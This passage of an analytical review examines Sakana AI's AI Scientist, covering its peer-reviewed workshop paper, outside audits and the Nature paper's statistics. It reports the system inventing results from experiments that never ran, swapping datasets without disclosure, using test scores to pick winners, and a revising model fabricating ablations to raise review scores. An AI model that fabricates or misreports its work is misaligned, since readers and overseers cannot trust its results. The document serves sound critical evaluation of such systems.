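| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

The two accounts don't explain the gap between 40 ideas and 161. The later figures are more detailed and probably more reliable.

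The successful paper, on compositional regularisation, had by far the most drafts. The system wrote 24 drafts from at most eight experiments, so it must have written up some experiments more than once. The team may have been partly choosing between different write-ups of the same results.

Lu and colleagues describe three rounds of filtering. First, people checked that each idea fitted the workshop and that current models could realistically carry it out. Next, they dropped experiments that crashed, did not faithfully test the hypothesis, or produced no working node in the first two stages of the tree search. Finally, they checked the papers for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and incorrect length.

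The supplement says the three submitted papers showed "conceptual soundness, experimental rigor, and professional presentation". The team's own reviews do not support this. Two of the three papers contained question marks in place of citations, one had several duplicated figures, and the team rated the presentation of both as poor. Either the team applied its criteria loosely or the drafts it rejected were worse.

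### Selecting and editing

The team defends this process mainly by arguing that selecting a paper does not change it. Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text. Without the filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with many weaker ones, at a higher total cost. Yamada and colleagues compare the team to a professor who reviews many students' work and decides what is ready to submit.

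The comparison is reasonable as far as authorship goes. Human researchers also abandon projects and submit only what they think is good enough, so the workshop's other papers had gone through some selection too. Choosing the best draft is a legitimate way to test whether the system can write a paper of this standard at all.

The trouble is that selection hides how often the system succeeds. Suppose only one draft in 20 is good enough for a workshop. The chance that a batch of 24 contains at least one good draft is then

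1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

or 71%, if the drafts are independent. Drafts of the same experiment are not independent, so the real chance would differ, but the point holds. A system that fails 95% of the time can look successful if an expert picks out its best work. The expert's judgement is also part of what produced the result, and a user without that expertise would get less from the same system.

Yamada and colleagues are open about having selected the three papers. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, and left the success rate to future work. Submitting every paper would have avoided selection, but they did not want to send them all to peer review, which was considerate. They could instead have submitted three drafts chosen at random, or paid experts to grade all 37 outside the workshop.

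People also shaped the papers before any drafts existed, though their help did not amount to writing them. They did more than Sakana AI described when it wrote that they "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers. For the pest paper, the team also found suitable datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, chose an idea that matched one of them, downloaded the data by hand, and cut it to a tenth of its size. The writing prompt was specific to ICBINB and told the model that negative and inconclusive findings were valid contributions.

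### The idea behind the successful paper

The table gives the scores of all three papers, including those from the team's own reviews. Only two workshop reviews of the label-noise paper are public.

| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Average | Team's score as a workshop paper | Team's score as a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Label noise | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |
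| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |

The successful paper's title is *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*. Compositional generalisation means understanding new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean will understand "jump twice" the first time they hear it, but neural networks often get such combinations wrong. Regularisation adds a penalty during training to steer a network towards a desired property.

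The system used an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as a running memory. The system proposed penalising large changes in the hidden state from one symbol to the next:

penalty = average of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖² over the sequence

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

Here hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The system wrote that smoother changes in the hidden state would encourage the network to build its answer from parts. It did not explain why, and the link is not obvious.

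To test the idea, the system trained networks to evaluate short arithmetic expressions such as 3+4 and 7\*2. It used 1,000 expressions for training and 200 for testing, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value. The ordinary LSTM reached about 84% accuracy. Raising λ reduced the penalty term, as intended, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. The system also reported that networks did worse on more complex arithmetic, with or without the penalty.

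The original, much more ambitious proposal included two standard tests of compositional generalisation, SCAN and COGS, as well as machine translation and comparisons with rival methods. None of these reached the finished paper. Human projects often shrink too, but this paper left out the tests that researchers designed for this exact question.

### What the reviewers liked

The reviewers agreed that the topic was important and liked the clear account of a method that failed. The reviewer who gave a 7 found the idea simple and interesting and praised the comparison with the baseline. Another, who gave a 6, thought the paper suited the workshop's theme very well and was worth discussing there.

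The reviewers also made sensible criticisms. All of them wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should help. They pointed out that the system had tested only LSTMs, and only on artificial arithmetic, so the result might not apply to other networks or tasks.

The reviewer who gave a 7 reported a confidence of 4 out of 5. One of the two who gave a 6 reported a 2, which on the workshop's form means that the reviewer stands by the assessment but may well have misunderstood important parts of the work. The other did not respond to the team's request for permission to publish the review. At least one of the three favourable scores is therefore weak evidence about the paper's technical quality.

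### Training and test data that were nearly the same

The team published an annotated copy of the paper and a review of its code. The worst problem it found was data leakage. The code makes each expression by picking two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator, such as plus or times, so there are only 81 possible expressions per operator. It draws the training and test sets at random from this pool without checking for overlap.

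Yamada and colleagues measured the overlap by generating the data ten times with addition and multiplication. The overlap averaged 57%, and they warned that it could significantly affect the reliability of the results.

The true overlap was probably much higher. With two operators, the published code can produce only 162 different expressions. The chance that any one of them is missing from 1,000 random draws is

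(161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

so about 99.8% of the test questions should also be in the training data. With all four operators the figure is still about 95%. The 57% may come from counting repeated test questions only once. A random set of 200 test questions would contain about 115 different expressions, and 115 is 57% of 200.

Either figure undermines the paper, because the experiment depends on the system's claim that the test expressions were "not seen during training". If nearly every test question was also a training question, the 84% accuracy mostly measures how well the network learned its training data. The remaining errors would mostly be sums it had seen and failed to learn, which has little to do with combining familiar parts in new ways.

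The reviewers could have suspected this, since the paper gives the size of both sets and examples of the expressions. But they would have had to work out how few such expressions exist, and the paper does not state that the numbers have only one digit.

### A penalty on the wrong part of the network

The code also does not match the paper, which describes a penalty on the LSTM's hidden states. The code applies the penalty to the network's embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a single symbol, such as 3 or +, before the LSTM processes it, so it contains no information about the rest of the expression.

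This changes what the experiment tested. A penalty on hidden states encourages the network to update its memory smoothly, whereas a penalty on embeddings encourages it to represent neighbouring symbols in similar ways and is smallest when every symbol has the same embedding. A network can't do arithmetic if it can't distinguish 3 from 7, so it is not surprising that a stronger penalty failed to help.

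The team treated this mainly as confusing terminology and asked for clearer notation, but it seems more serious than that. The most favourable reviewer liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden representations, which the experiment did not test. The paper's negative result comes from a different method than the one it describes, tested mostly on questions the network had already seen.

### Misread figures and other mistakes

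The system also misread one of the paper's best results. In an experiment reported in the appendix, it added attention to the LSTM, which lets a network weigh every symbol in the input instead of relying only on its latest hidden state. The plot shows 100% accuracy with attention, far above the ordinary LSTM, but the system wrote that the two performed about the same and concluded that attention doesn't solve the problem.

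The team reran this experiment to check the perfect score. With the original digits, the network with attention again got 100%, and the ordinary LSTM got 85%. With numbers from 10 to 19, the scores were 56% and 0%. The team concluded that the original task was too easy for the network with attention. Attention helped a great deal on both tasks, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

One reviewer had asked whether transformers, a type of network built around attention, would do better than LSTMs. The paper's appendix, which reviewers did not have to read, already contained a partial answer, but the system had misreported it.

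The claim about complexity is doubtful too. The published code gives every expression exactly one operator, so "more complex" seems to mean a wider choice of operators, not longer expressions. The introduction mentions nested expressions, but the data contain none.

Other faults are smaller:

- The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and others, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997.
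- A caption reports falling accuracy where the plot shows rising loss.
- A figure that is supposed to compare several dropout rates (a setting that switches off parts of the network during training) shows only one.
- The list of settings includes values of λ that the system never tested.

The team gave the paper a 5 (borderline accept) as a workshop submission and a 4 as a conference submission. The 5 is lower than any of the workshop reviewers' scores but still seems generous given the faults in the code. But nobody checked the code behind the other 40 papers at the workshop, and some of those may also have had hidden mistakes.

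### A paper with results from experiments that never ran

The second submission, *Unveiling the Impact of Label Noise on Model Calibration in Deep Learning*, addresses a good question. Label noise means wrong answers in the training data, such as a cat photo labeled as a dog. Researchers know it makes a network less accurate. The system investigated whether it also damages calibration, the match between how confident a network is and how often it is right.

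The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a network is 90% confident about 100 images and gets 70 of them right, the error for that group is 0.2. The team checked the system's code for this measure against a standard library and found it correct.

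The paper's account of the results is much worse. The system wrote that temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence after training, gave only limited improvements. The code implements temperature scaling but never uses it. The paper also reports consistent results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, without a figure to support them.

Yamada and colleagues suggest a likely cause for the temperature-scaling claim. The writing step had access to the original plans and the code, both of which included temperature scaling, and the model did not detect that the experiment had never been run. A possible fix is to give the writing step only the results of completed runs.

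Even the genuine results contain errors. The system reported a starting accuracy of 85% when its own plot showed about 75%, and a highest calibration error of 0.35 when the plot showed about 0.24. It also reported training for 100 passes through the data, but the code used 20 or 30.

Both published reviews gave the paper a 3, or "clear rejection", with confidence scores of 5 and 4. One reviewer could not see how the results supported the main claim. The other called the paper unfinished and noticed that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, which was a sign of the missing experiment. That reviewer had not seen the code, so in this case human review caught some of the system's worst behaviour.

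### A pest paper with little about pests

The third submission, *Real-world Challenges in Pest Detection using Deep Learning*, was the only applied paper of the three. The system took a network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further to recognise 22 types of crop pests and diseases. It then blurred the test images, shifted them and changed their brightness to imitate farm conditions.

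For this, the system invented an Environmental Robustness Score, which is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on normal ones. The code calculates it correctly, but the score can mislead. A useless network that gets 10% right on both sets of images scores a perfect 1, while one that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9.

In the second half of the paper, on "multi-dataset training", the system trained separate networks on satellite images, medical images and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The term normally means training one network on several datasets. The system then drew conclusions about pest detection from the results. For example, it took the poor performance of the network trained on medical images as a sign of trouble in adapting to pests, although that network had never been trained on pest images.

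The code shows that the system had earlier written a version that trained a single network on all three datasets, with a method for adapting between them, but that version failed to run. The team thinks the system would probably have chosen it if it had worked, but the system used a simpler version that ran without errors. The tree search favours working code, and in this case it replaced the planned experiment with one that did not answer the question, while the paper kept the original description.

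Its reviewers gave it scores of 3, 7 and 4. The reviewer who gave it a 3 found the experiments unmotivated and objected that the paper was about real farms but had not tested anything on a real farm. The reviewer who gave it a 4 wanted a major revision, and the one who gave it a 7 accepted the paper's description of its work and asked mainly for more references.

The pest paper's 7 matches the successful paper's highest score. With two more reviewers like the one who gave that 7, the pest paper would have passed despite its faults. In a test of only three papers, one paper's luck with reviewers matters a lot.

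### What one success in three is worth

ICBINB accepted 70% of its submissions. If three ordinary papers each have a 70% chance, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

or about 97%. Getting one paper over the bar is therefore what almost any group of three typical submissions would achieve. The team's three did somewhat worse than typical, since three ordinary papers would on average have about two acceptances. But a group of three ordinary papers would still get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time, so this is not strong evidence that the system's papers were below average.

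The result also says very little about the system's true rate of success. The table shows how likely different outcomes would be for a range of possible rates:

| True acceptance rate | Chance of at least one in three | Chance of exactly one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 14% |
| 10% | 27% | 24% |
| 33% | 70% | 44% |
| 50% | 88% | 38% |
| 70% | 97% | 19% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 3% |

One success in three papers would be unsurprising if the true success rate were anywhere from about 10% to 70%. A standard 95% confidence interval is even wider, from about 1% to 91%.

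Even this range applies only to papers that experts chose from a larger pool. The success rate for unselected drafts is probably lower, but the experiment can't show by how much. Reviewers saw only three of the 37 drafts, so one success in 37 can't be treated as that rate.

The experiment is best understood as the first demonstration that a system could write a whole paper that human reviewers would score above the bar at a recognised workshop. One example is enough to show this. The low bar and small sample don't change that, but they make the result a poor basis for claims about how good the system's research usually is. The faults in the code are also a reason not to treat the reviewers' approval as a sign that the research was correct.

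At a main conference, authors answer the reviewers' objections and often run new experiments. ICBINB had no formal rebuttal stage, so the experiment also left out this part of peer review. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that neither the system nor the Automated Reviewer can take part in a rebuttal automatically. To answer the reviewers' first question, why the penalty should help, the system would have had to detect that its code penalised the wrong thing.

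### Carl and Zochi

In early 2025, two other companies made similar claims about AI-generated work they had submitted to human peer review. Autoscience announced that its system, Carl, had produced peer-reviewed research, and Intology reported on a system called Zochi.

Lu and colleagues argue that neither Carl nor Zochi was as automated as The AI Scientist. People wrote the related work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. Carl's papers also went to a "Tiny Papers" track with lower standards, which accepted them even though the reviewers on average recommended rejection. Intology described Zochi's work as a collaboration between people and AI, with people steering the experiments and making the final figures.

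These descriptions come from a rival team that had an interest in being first. The claim to be first also depends on counting edits to a paper as human involvement, but not the choice of one draft from 24. That distinction is defensible because the system produced all the words and results in the chosen draft. Lu and colleagues add that neither rival system is openly available, which makes it hard to judge how often people stepped in. Anyone can download and run the template-free system.

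## Outside audits of the second system

Because the template-free system is public, outsiders have been able to run it on tasks of their own. The most detailed audit comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the system for four faults that can make weak research look strong:

- choosing easy benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods
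- data leakage
- reporting whichever measure of success makes the results look best
- trying many versions of a method and reporting only the one that did best on the test data

They ran the same tests on Agent Laboratory, another public research system. Both systems kept their default foundation models, except that the template-free system used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code because Anthropic had deprecated the original choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

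Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle instead of using existing datasets, which a model may have memorized in training or may choose just because they are popular. Either would have made the results harder to interpret. Each example in the puzzle is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, then write a paper about it.

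### A preference for easy benchmarks

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. The harder ones had more complex rules, more symbols or longer rows. The researchers gave the datasets random names, shuffled the list and prompted the system to choose four. In half the trials, the list also showed a made-up best previous accuracy for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

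The system generated 1,000 research ideas under each condition. Its choices of dataset fell into five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Previous results hidden | Previous results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18% | 47% |
| Moderate | 18% | 16% |
| Standard | 23% | 12% |
| Hard | 18% | 9% |
| Extreme | 23% | 16% |

The system's choices of dataset were spread fairly evenly when previous results were hidden, but nearly half went to the easiest datasets when it could see them. Most ideas named no dataset, although the prompt required it. Only 308 ideas named one with the results hidden, and 350 with them shown.

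This looks like cherry-picking, but it is unclear why the system did it. Easy datasets have high previous scores, which are harder to beat, so they aren't obviously the best choice for showing an improvement. The prompt also instructed the system to explain how its choices "align with your algorithm's strengths", which encourages favourable choices. Agent Laboratory had a cruder bias, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose datasets.

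### Perfect scores on the wrong data

To catch leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped some of the labels in the test data, so that "accept" became "reject" and the reverse. If 20% of the labels are wrong, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%:

highest honest accuracy ≈ 1 − share of flipped labels

A score well above this limit suggests that the system has seen the test answers or changed the test. The researchers ran the system 20 times, with 20% or 30% of the labels flipped.

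Five runs exceeded the limit. One exceeded it by only 0.3 points, which could be luck, but another reported 97.5% and three reported 100%. The researchers read the code and found that in these runs the system had used only part of the dataset or made a new one, but had not accessed the answers. The finished papers sometimes didn't disclose the change in data. A smaller sample of the original data would contain the same wrong labels, so the near-perfect scores probably came from new data without them.

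The other 15 runs all came within three points of the limit, so the system nearly solved the puzzle each time. Agent Laboratory did much worse, with several runs scoring around 50%, no better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues found no leakage, but they had divided the data into training and test sets before giving it to the system. In the successful workshop paper, where the team measured a 57% overlap, the system had generated the data itself. The audit shows that the system sometimes makes its own data even when it has a proper dataset, and it can then repeat the overlap.

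### Measures that nobody asked for

The test for misuse of metrics needed two measures that were equally reasonable but could disagree. Luo and colleagues defined both as a weighted accuracy:

weighted accuracy = total weight of the rows classified correctly / total weight of all rows

One measure weights each row by the number of different shapes it contains, and the other by the number of different colours. The researchers mislabelled either 30% of the test rows with the most shapes, which lowers the shape measure more, or 30% of those with the most colours, which lowers the colour measure more. With the shape-heavy rows mislabelled, a simple method scored 68.0% on the shape measure and 71.5% on the colour measure, so a system could make its results look better by reporting only the colour score.

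Across 40 runs, the template-free system reported both measures 22 times and the shape measure alone twice. Those two runs came from the setting where the shape measure was the less favorable of the two, so there is no sign of deliberate misuse.

But in the remaining 16 runs, the system reported neither. It used other measures, such as the F1 score, the training loss or one it had devised. The prompt partly allowed this by asking for metrics "like" these two, but it also required final results on "the provided metrics". Ignoring the requested metrics in 40% of runs is a serious fault, because nobody can compare those results with earlier work.

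### Choosing winners by their test scores

The clearest fault is in how the tree search chooses its best node. The language model that picks the most promising node has access to test scores, which should be used only for the final evaluation.

To find out whether this affects its choices, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from each. The candidates had a clear order, with the best one ahead on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores, giving the worst candidate the best test score, and left everything else alone. The model chose between the candidates ten times per project, for 200 choices in each condition:

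| Rank on training and validation data | Times chosen, original test scores | Times chosen, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 164 | 63 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 (worst) | 0 | 98 |

The model never chose the worst candidate before the reversal but chose it nearly half the time afterward, which shows that it was using test scores. Agent Laboratory had the same fault in a milder form, choosing the worst candidate 10% of the time after the reversal, up from 1%.

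The reversed scores are artificial, and a sensible person might also distrust a method that does well in training and badly on the test. The trouble is that a test score stops being a fair test once it has influenced the choice. Suppose the system tries 12 equally good versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 200 questions. Chance alone moves each score by about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

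or 2.8 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 12 will be about 4.6 points too high on average, so the paper would report nearly 85%. With 10,000 test questions, the same effect is only about 0.65 points. The bias is therefore worst in small experiments, which are the kind the system usually runs. Repeating the winning experiment with new random seeds removes only part of it, because the test questions stay the same.

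### What a reader of the paper can't see

Luo and colleagues also measured how easy these faults are to find. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, and labelled them by hand. They then prompted an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for the fault in either the finished paper alone or the paper together with its logs and code. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

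| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The journal version, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, October 2026), gives an even larger gap, with 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% from the full records.

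Part of the gap comes from the test's design. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare, so the researchers planted some examples. To plant leakage, they edited the code and changed the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no sign of the leakage. But the workshop reviewers' experience suggests that real leakage can be just as invisible in a paper.

The AI auditor is also not reliable enough to use without human review. In the 2025 tests with full records, it found 78% of the faults but raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 10 out of 100 papers had a particular fault, the auditor would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The warnings could help a human reviewer decide where to look, but a conference shouldn't reject papers based on them alone.

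### Lower grades than the first system

Two other groups used an AI grader, DeepReviewer-14B, to compare published papers from several research systems. The position paper *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports grades for 28 papers from five systems. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) compares the same five systems with the group's own, Jr. AI Scientist. That system builds on the template-free system but starts from a published paper and that paper's code.

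DeepReviewer scores papers from 1 to 10, and a 6 means acceptable quality.

| System | Papers | Zhu and colleagues | Miyai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-based | 10 | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | 3 | 2.33 | 2.75 |
| AI Researcher | 7 | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.63 | 4.50 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | not tested | 5.75 |

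The template-free system came last in both comparisons, below the version it was meant to replace. This is weak evidence that it is worse, because the three papers are almost certainly the workshop submissions, which were limited to four pages and written for a workshop on failures. A grader applying the standards for a full conference paper would probably mark them down for both their length and their subject. The workshop's human reviewers gave the system's three submissions an average of 4.67, twice the average from Zhu and colleagues.

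The two comparisons also provide little more evidence than one would, since they used the same grader and apparently the same papers. Even so, their scores differ by up to 0.68 points, more than half the gap between the two versions of The AI Scientist in the first comparison. Some of the people doing the grading also had a stake in the results. Several researchers behind the position paper had built DeepReviewer, and several had built CycleResearcher, which came second in their table.

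Zhu and colleagues argue that research systems are good at ideas but bad at carrying them out, and they note that DeepReviewer found "experimental weakness" in all 28 papers. That figure would mean more with a comparison group. Reviewers also ask for more experiments in good human papers, so a grader might find this weakness in almost any paper.

Jr. AI Scientist's lead is also smaller than it looks. Miyai and colleagues chose its three papers from a set of 18 with an average score of 5.30. They reported that some higher-scoring papers they left out contained more invented numbers and claims.

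AI reviews can also make papers less honest. Jr. AI Scientist revises its drafts using feedback from the reviewer programs of both versions of The AI Scientist. When the feedback included a request for more ablation studies, the writing model often made up the results, and the review score went up. Telling the model not to invent data did not fully stop this. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the experiments that had actually been run helped more.

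### Invented results in papers nobody selected

The workshop papers were the best of many drafts, so they are weak evidence of the system's usual output. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) provides better evidence. The benchmark contains 201 open-ended research tasks based on workshops at the main machine learning conferences. Chen and colleagues ran the template-free system on ten of them, using o4-mini as the foundation model throughout. The system made one attempt at each task, and nobody chose between drafts. The papers cost an average of $1.88 each.

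Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the results, with the code attached, on a scale of 1 to 10. The system averaged 4.25, below the benchmark's acceptance threshold of 6. MLR-Agent, a simpler system that Chen and colleagues had built, averaged 3.95.

The judges behind these averages ranked the two systems in opposite order. Gemini gave the template-free system 5.00 and MLR-Agent 2.20, while Claude gave them 3.50 and 5.70, so the scores can't show which system is better. MLR-Agent ran its experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Claude judge may have favoured work by the same model. Both judges gave each system an average below 6.

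In the more useful test, the AI judges searched each paper for specific kinds of false content, and human annotators checked the evidence. Almost all of the template-free system's ten papers contained experimental results that were made up or came from experiments that never ran, and almost all described methods that the code did not implement. Incorrect citations were less common than in MLR-Agent's papers, half of which had them.

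The benchmark's best-known figure is that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. It comes from ten tasks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out for MLR-Agent, and is not a measurement of The AI Scientist.

Ten papers are too few to estimate a precise rate, and the annotators may have missed some problems because they mainly checked those the AI judges had already flagged. The system might also have done better with its usual mix of models than with o4-mini alone. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence of a common fault than the single workshop paper that reported on temperature scaling it never used. They also fit Beel and colleagues' finding that four of seven papers from the first system contained wrong or invented numbers.

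### Scaffold or model?

A better foundation model would fix some of these faults, while others need changes to the scaffold. None of the audits ran the template-free system with several foundation models to see which faults remained, so deciding which faults belong in which group is partly a judgement.

Selection by test score comes mainly from the scaffold, which shows test results to the model that picks the winner. The scaffold could hide those results until the end, so that nobody has to rely on a more careful model to ignore them.

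The preference for easy datasets and the use of unrequested measures look more like faults of the models, because the prompts stated the task fairly clearly and the models did not follow them reliably. Zhu and colleagues also blame the models for poor execution. They cite PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the template-free system's original coding model, scored 1.8% on getting its code to run properly and 0.7% on matching the published results. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

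Replaced datasets and invented results involve both the model and the scaffold. The model writes the false sentence or the code that makes new data, and the scaffold does not check that the program loaded the right file or that each number in the paper appears in the logs. Miyai and colleagues' system used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, for coding and had extra checks on its writing, but its papers still described minor experiments that never took place.

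### The proposed remedies

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with every paper an AI system produces. They also want developers to test their systems for the four faults and release these records. Beel and colleagues had suggested something similar after testing the first system. The proposal is practical because the scaffold already saves most of this material, but someone would still have to read it.

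The other groups' proposals are compatible with this one. Zhu and colleagues would label AI-generated papers, keep them in a central archive and use automated graders to screen out the weakest before human review. Chen and colleagues want systems to check that an idea is feasible before starting work on it. Miyai and colleagues call for AI reviewers that can read the code and results as well as the paper.

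The *Nature* paper adopts little of this. Lu and colleagues agree that developing standards for disclosing and evaluating AI-generated research is "a critical next step", but they do not propose that authors submit logs. Their Automated Reviewer still reads only the finished paper. They did publish the search tree from one run and their own code reviews of the three workshop papers, which is more than most authors provide.

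The *Nature* paper's list of common failures includes incorrect implementations, weak methods and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations, but not choosing experiments by their test scores or replacing a dataset without disclosing it. *Nature* received the manuscript two months before the Carnegie Mellon audit appeared and accepted it five months after, so the team had time to respond.

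## The Nature paper: new results, changed claims and reception

Most of the *Nature* paper describes systems and tests that the team had already made public. The main new evidence is two graphs of Automated Reviewer scores, one comparing papers by older and newer foundation models and the other comparing papers based on fewer and more experiments. Lu and colleagues take the first graph as a strong sign that future versions of The AI Scientist will be "substantially more capable".

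### Newer models score higher

For the first graph, the team ran The AI Scientist with 11 foundation models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The oldest was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newest was a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The graph has 13 points because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each appear twice, apparently once for each system. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues explain that each point for the template-free system averages six papers, two write-ups for each of three ideas. Each point for the template-based system averages only three papers. (The supplement's list of models includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which isn't on the graph, and omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is. This looks like a clerical error.)

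Papers by newer models scored higher on average. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (linear fit, R² = 0.517), and a relationship this strong would almost never appear if date and score were unrelated (P < 0.00001).

That P value looks too good for 13 points. The standard test for a straight line through n points uses

t = √(R² / (1 − R²)) × √(n − 2)

With 13 points, t is about 3.4 and the P value is about 0.006. At this R², a P value below 0.00001 requires about 30 points, so the team probably fitted the line to individual papers. But papers by the same model share its strengths and weaknesses, and some also share an idea, so they aren't independent. The trend is probably real, since even 0.006 would be fairly strong evidence, but it is less certain than the published P value suggests.

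The scores are also still low. Every average is below 6, the team's 2024 threshold for a conference paper. Lu and colleagues write that papers by recent models "approach borderline acceptability" for workshops. A conference score of 4 is borderline for a workshop by the supplement's rule of thumb, so the phrase seems to mean an average near 4.

A model released later may write better code, follow instructions more closely, handle longer documents or just write more smoothly, and a graph by release date can't separate these improvements. The settings also differed between models. For coding, the supplement lists a limit of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply for Claude Sonnet 4 and 8,192 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the newer model could write much longer programs.

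Between developers, the date predicts much less. The supplement includes newer scores for the first system's 2024 runs, which used four models that all came out in the middle of that year. Combining the three templates gives these averages:

| Model | Finished papers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | 1.2 |

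Llama 3.1 came out two months after GPT-4o, yet its papers scored less than half as much. The graph leaves out both Llama and DeepSeek Coder. Including Llama would probably have weakened the trend, though the graph may still fairly represent models from the three developers it covers.

A bigger problem is that the scores may partly reflect how polished the writing is. The Automated Reviewer receives only the text of a paper, and it may have done well in validation by recognising polish. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the accepted ICLR papers in that test were final versions, which authors can improve after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. A reviewer that favours polish would give higher scores to newer models that write more smoothly.

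The *Nature* paper gives some evidence that newer models write papers that look better to a reviewer, but little evidence about whether those papers are more often correct. The team could check correctness by having people count the coding errors and invented results in papers by older and newer models, but the *Nature* paper includes no such count.

### More experiments score higher too

The second graph covers only the template-free system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, and shows its scores for tree searches of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes. Each point is labelled "n = 30", which refers to 30 reviews, not 30 papers. Lu and colleagues explain in the supplement that the system wrote six papers at each size, again two for each of three ideas, and that the Automated Reviewer graded each paper five times.

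The node counts cover only the last two of the four stages, the main experiments and the ablation studies. At the largest size, each of these stages had 16 nodes. For the smaller sizes, the team reused the saved main experiments but considered only the first two, four or eight nodes. It took the best of these and gave the ablation stage the same number of nodes.

This design is sensible because all four sizes start from the same earlier work, so luck causes less of the difference between them. But it makes the increase in computing look larger than it was. In the settings for the model comparison, the first two stages have 16 or 20 nodes each. If the team used the same settings here, the total budget rose from 36 to 44 nodes in the smallest search to 64 to 72 in the largest, which is less than double, while the graph shows an eightfold increase.

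Scores rose with the number of nodes, and Lu and colleagues call the correlation strong, but the increase was small. The graph's axis runs from 3.2 to 4.0, so scores rose by at most about 0.8 points on a 10-point scale. Even the largest search produced papers that averaged around "borderline reject".

That gain took three doublings, or no more than about 0.27 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 4 to 6 would take another seven or eight doublings, or nearly 6,000 nodes. There is no good reason to expect the trend to stay linear over such a range, but the calculation suggests that more searching alone won't get the system's papers into a main conference.

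The error bars are probably too narrow. A standard error is the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of independent observations. The team counted all 30 reviews as independent, so it divided by √30, or about 5.5. But if the five reviews of each paper mostly agree, they add little information beyond a single review. The right divisor is then closer to √6, for the six papers, or about 2.4, and the bars should be more than twice as wide.

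More nodes could also raise the score without improving the research. The Carnegie Mellon audit found that the system chooses its best node partly by test results, and a larger search is more likely to include one that did well by chance.

Both graphs also seem to cover a narrow range of topics. In the data statement, Lu and colleagues list the Waterbirds and CelebA image collections for these experiments, which suggests that the ideas were mainly about shortcuts in image recognition. The trends might differ for language models or theory.

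### The team's argument for rapid progress

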